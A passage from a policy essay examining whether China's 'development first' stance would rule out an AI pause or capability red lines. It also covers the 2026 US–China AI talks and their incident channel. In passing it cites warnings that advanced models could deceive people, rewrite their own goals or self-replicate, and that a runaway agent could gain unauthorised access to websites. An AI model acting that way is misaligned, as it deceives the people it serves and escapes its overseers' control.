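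Singer urged Britain to take up three proposals from a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists. Governments would prepare together for emergencies, set up a system to stop developers from continuing with models that show certain levels of risk, and fund independent research on checking developers' safety claims. He argued that all three could work between countries that do not trust each other, because they were unlikely to strengthen China's military or reveal Western secrets. A government that puts development first would have to concede the most on the second proposal, because it would be a frontier-risk limit.

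The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, offers a more hopeful reading. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, its three-page memo from April 2026, lists eleven items as signs that China wants to coordinate. They include Zhang Jun's stop button, Ding Xuexiang's warning about reckless competition, the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons and Andrew Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

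MIRI's memo is good evidence that Chinese officials would come to a negotiation, but weaker evidence of what they would accept. It mixes official statements with the views of scientists, who do not speak for the government. Its only item about an actual slowdown is Zeng Yi's signature on the 2023 call for a pause. The memo quotes China's 2023 initiative on risk and on a possible international body, but leaves out the initiative's demand for an equal right to develop AI. The encouraging statements are useful to someone who thinks China will never talk, but predicting how China would choose between limits and development requires reading them alongside its statements on development.

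Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, holds both views. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that if AI improved itself until it far surpassed human ability, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan thought this significant because Gao advises the government and was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI.

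In December 2026 Gao told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, he did not want regulators to curb progress over any single worry, but he made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy but does not speak for the government. Even so, his remark is closer to the claim that development comes first than anything the diplomats have said about AI. It also shows that someone can understand the worst risk well and still object to a general slowdown.

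Sheehan expected China's safety work to grow along with its effort to catch up. If he is right, putting development first increases both the danger and the effort to contain it, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. China's 2025 standards for generative AI left out deception and self-replication, which suggests that the rules were then lagging behind the danger.

### The American version

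American policy also puts development first. In September 2026 President Donald Trump played down calls for his government to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). After meeting Xi that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, which cites Reuters.

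Bessent's remark closely parallels the Chinese slogan, because it treats falling behind as the main danger and faster development as the remedy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was blunter about whose safety counts. He said, "We don't work for the global order", in IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, and added that each government would always act in its own interest. The developer in the invented example reasons the same way when it leaves out nine-tenths of the damage.

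This attitude exists in both parties. Sullivan worked hard in the Biden administration to keep the United States ahead, and he still thinks competition makes diplomacy essential.

The United States and China have very different traditions but have reached similar policies, which suggests that rivalry, rather than a peculiarly Chinese doctrine, explains much of what both do. This similarity does not make the policies safe, because the risk is higher if each country waits for the other to slow down than if only one does. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in VOA's report that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. A country with no hope of winning might accept limits more readily.

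### A pause and a capability red line

A pause would be a hard test of the doctrine because it stops frontier work whether or not any system has proved dangerous. China should refuse a pause under the priority claim. It has much less reason to refuse under the precondition claim, since a country with its engineers, computing power and existing models would not fall below any plausible minimum during a six-month pause. Under the equal-weight claim, the answer would depend on how much safety work developers could do during the pause.

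China's position in the AI race may matter as much as any of these claims. If everyone paused, whoever was ahead would stay ahead, but if only the leading American companies paused, China could catch up. A trailing government that cared only about rivalry would therefore oppose an equal pause and welcome a one-sided one, though its preferences might reverse once it took the lead. A government's response to a proposed pause could thus reflect its position in the race as much as its beliefs about safety.

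Neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly put a pause on the agenda of their new AI talks. In October 2026, China Economic Net, a state news site, carried a commentary suggesting subjects for the two countries to discuss: limits on how people use AI, keeping systems safe and controllable, malicious use, and hidden dangers that emerge suddenly. The commentary did not mention slowing down, and it warned that technological barriers between countries would raise the cost of innovation.

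A capability red line should be much easier for China to accept, because developers could continue all work below it. Some influential Chinese figures have already endorsed the idea. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and the West issued a statement recommending red lines that frontier AI should not cross. According to Sheehan, the signatories included Yao and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments that leading AI firms made at a summit in Seoul.

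In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN, urging governments to agree on red lines and ways to enforce them by the end of 2026. *Humanity’s Fate Can’t Be Entrusted to Algorithms*, an opinion article from the Chinese news organisation Caixin Global, cites the call alongside China's own initiative. According to the outlet's summary, the article argues that good governance reduces risk without hindering technological development. That is easy to say while no developer is near a red line, but once a company's best model is about to cross one, the line limits development.

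Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals resembles a red line. But at the same forum, Xue Lan warned that even a leading developer might not foresee when its model would cross such a line, according to Free Press Journal. In that case, the developer would discover the problem only after building the system. To be safe, it would have to stop some distance before the line, and a government that counts delay as insecurity has a strong incentive to keep that distance short.

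So far Xi and Trump have come closer to limiting how AI is used than how capable it becomes. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor this, or what counts as a major operation. Even a strict version of the agreement would let both countries build AI systems of any capability, as long as a person approved each important military action.

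Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed some minimal limits on superintelligence would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Without a definition, there is no red line yet for China to accept or refuse.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The most direct official Chinese response to a proposed slowdown came in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on companies to slow how quickly they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Two days later Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented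 his remark as a response to the calls to slow down.

Guo's reply looks less clearly like a rejection when read with the question, published by Sputnik's Chinese service, part of a Russian state news agency. The reporter asked about the call to slow down and, in the same sentence, about a claim that China's strength in AI could threaten American national security. Guo may have been objecting to either. The Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering", 散播各种威胁叙事, literally means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which fits a complaint about people who call China a threat at least as well as one about people who fear AI.

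Amodei had given him grounds for that complaint. In the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wrote that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation. AP reported that Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

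Asking China to slow down while a rival keeps its lead is a poor test of Chinese doctrine, because almost any government in that position would object, whether or not it put development first. A better test would be to offer China equal, verifiable limits on both countries' largest training projects and leave chip controls to other talks.

Guo was more conciliatory the next day. According to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), he said the incredible speed of AI development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He repeated that China emphasizes development and security equally, and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He also pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before, which updates its classification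 of risks.

In the remarks PTI quotes, Guo treated speed as a reason for better safeguards and neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. This fits the equal-weight claim, but it leaves open what China would do if safeguards could not keep up.

By December, Amodei and Altman had written that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had done real competitive harm. Amodei also wanted a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. At the Hong Kong forum that month, Chinese experts answered the American executives more directly. Free Press Journal reported that panellists agreed the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

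Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. His suspicion of vested interests is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead. But market forces do not make a company pay for most of the harm it might cause abroad. Waiting for evidence works when early accidents are small enough to learn from.

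Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison supports more restraint than he seemed to intend. Regulators do not let airlines carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. A similar system for frontier AI would delay some models and stop others. Gong did propose one part of such a system, a legal duty to report serious incidents.

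Gao's exception and Amodei's speed limit both concern systems that change themselves in ways their makers did not plan. But Amodei would slow the process before anyone knows that a particular system is dangerous, while Gao would not slow AI progress in general.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments began to discuss these questions in 2026 but have achieved little so far. At their summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said the dialogue would produce a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that handling chip disputes in separate meetings could improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

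Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the first session of the AI talks between China and the US took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, who lead those consultations, chaired it. The talks therefore involved senior officials who can make bargains, but the same officials negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily delay work on safety.

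At the Washington summit later that month, the two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called the arrangement a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Asked about Trump's preferred term, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

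An incident channel doesn't require either country to slow down, which is probably why they could agree on it. It could still limit the damage from an accident, especially if one government might otherwise mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

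Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to alert each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Gong wanted the two sides to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident. None of these steps conflicts with putting development first, so that doctrine would be a poor explanation if China and the United States failed to complete them.

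On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rubio said the same day that officials had held technical discussions but had nothing to announce. The United States tightened its chip controls six days later.

When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said their countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting includes the same commitment and Trump's wish to cooperate on superintelligence. It does not mention the understanding on military decisions that Bessent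 announced, or any limit on building AI. China may have left a sensitive subject out of a short summary, but until Beijing confirms the understanding, Bessent's account is the main evidence for it.

UDN reported two days after the meeting that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. Web searches have found no account of that session, so it is unclear whether it happened. In early December, Free Press Journal said that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

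Three days before the planned session, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese news organisation Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had spoken only of exchanging testing practices, which leaves each company free to ignore the results. A shared requirement would oblige a Chinese company to delay a model that failed, so Beijing would have to choose between development and safety in an actual case. Xi and Trump are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.
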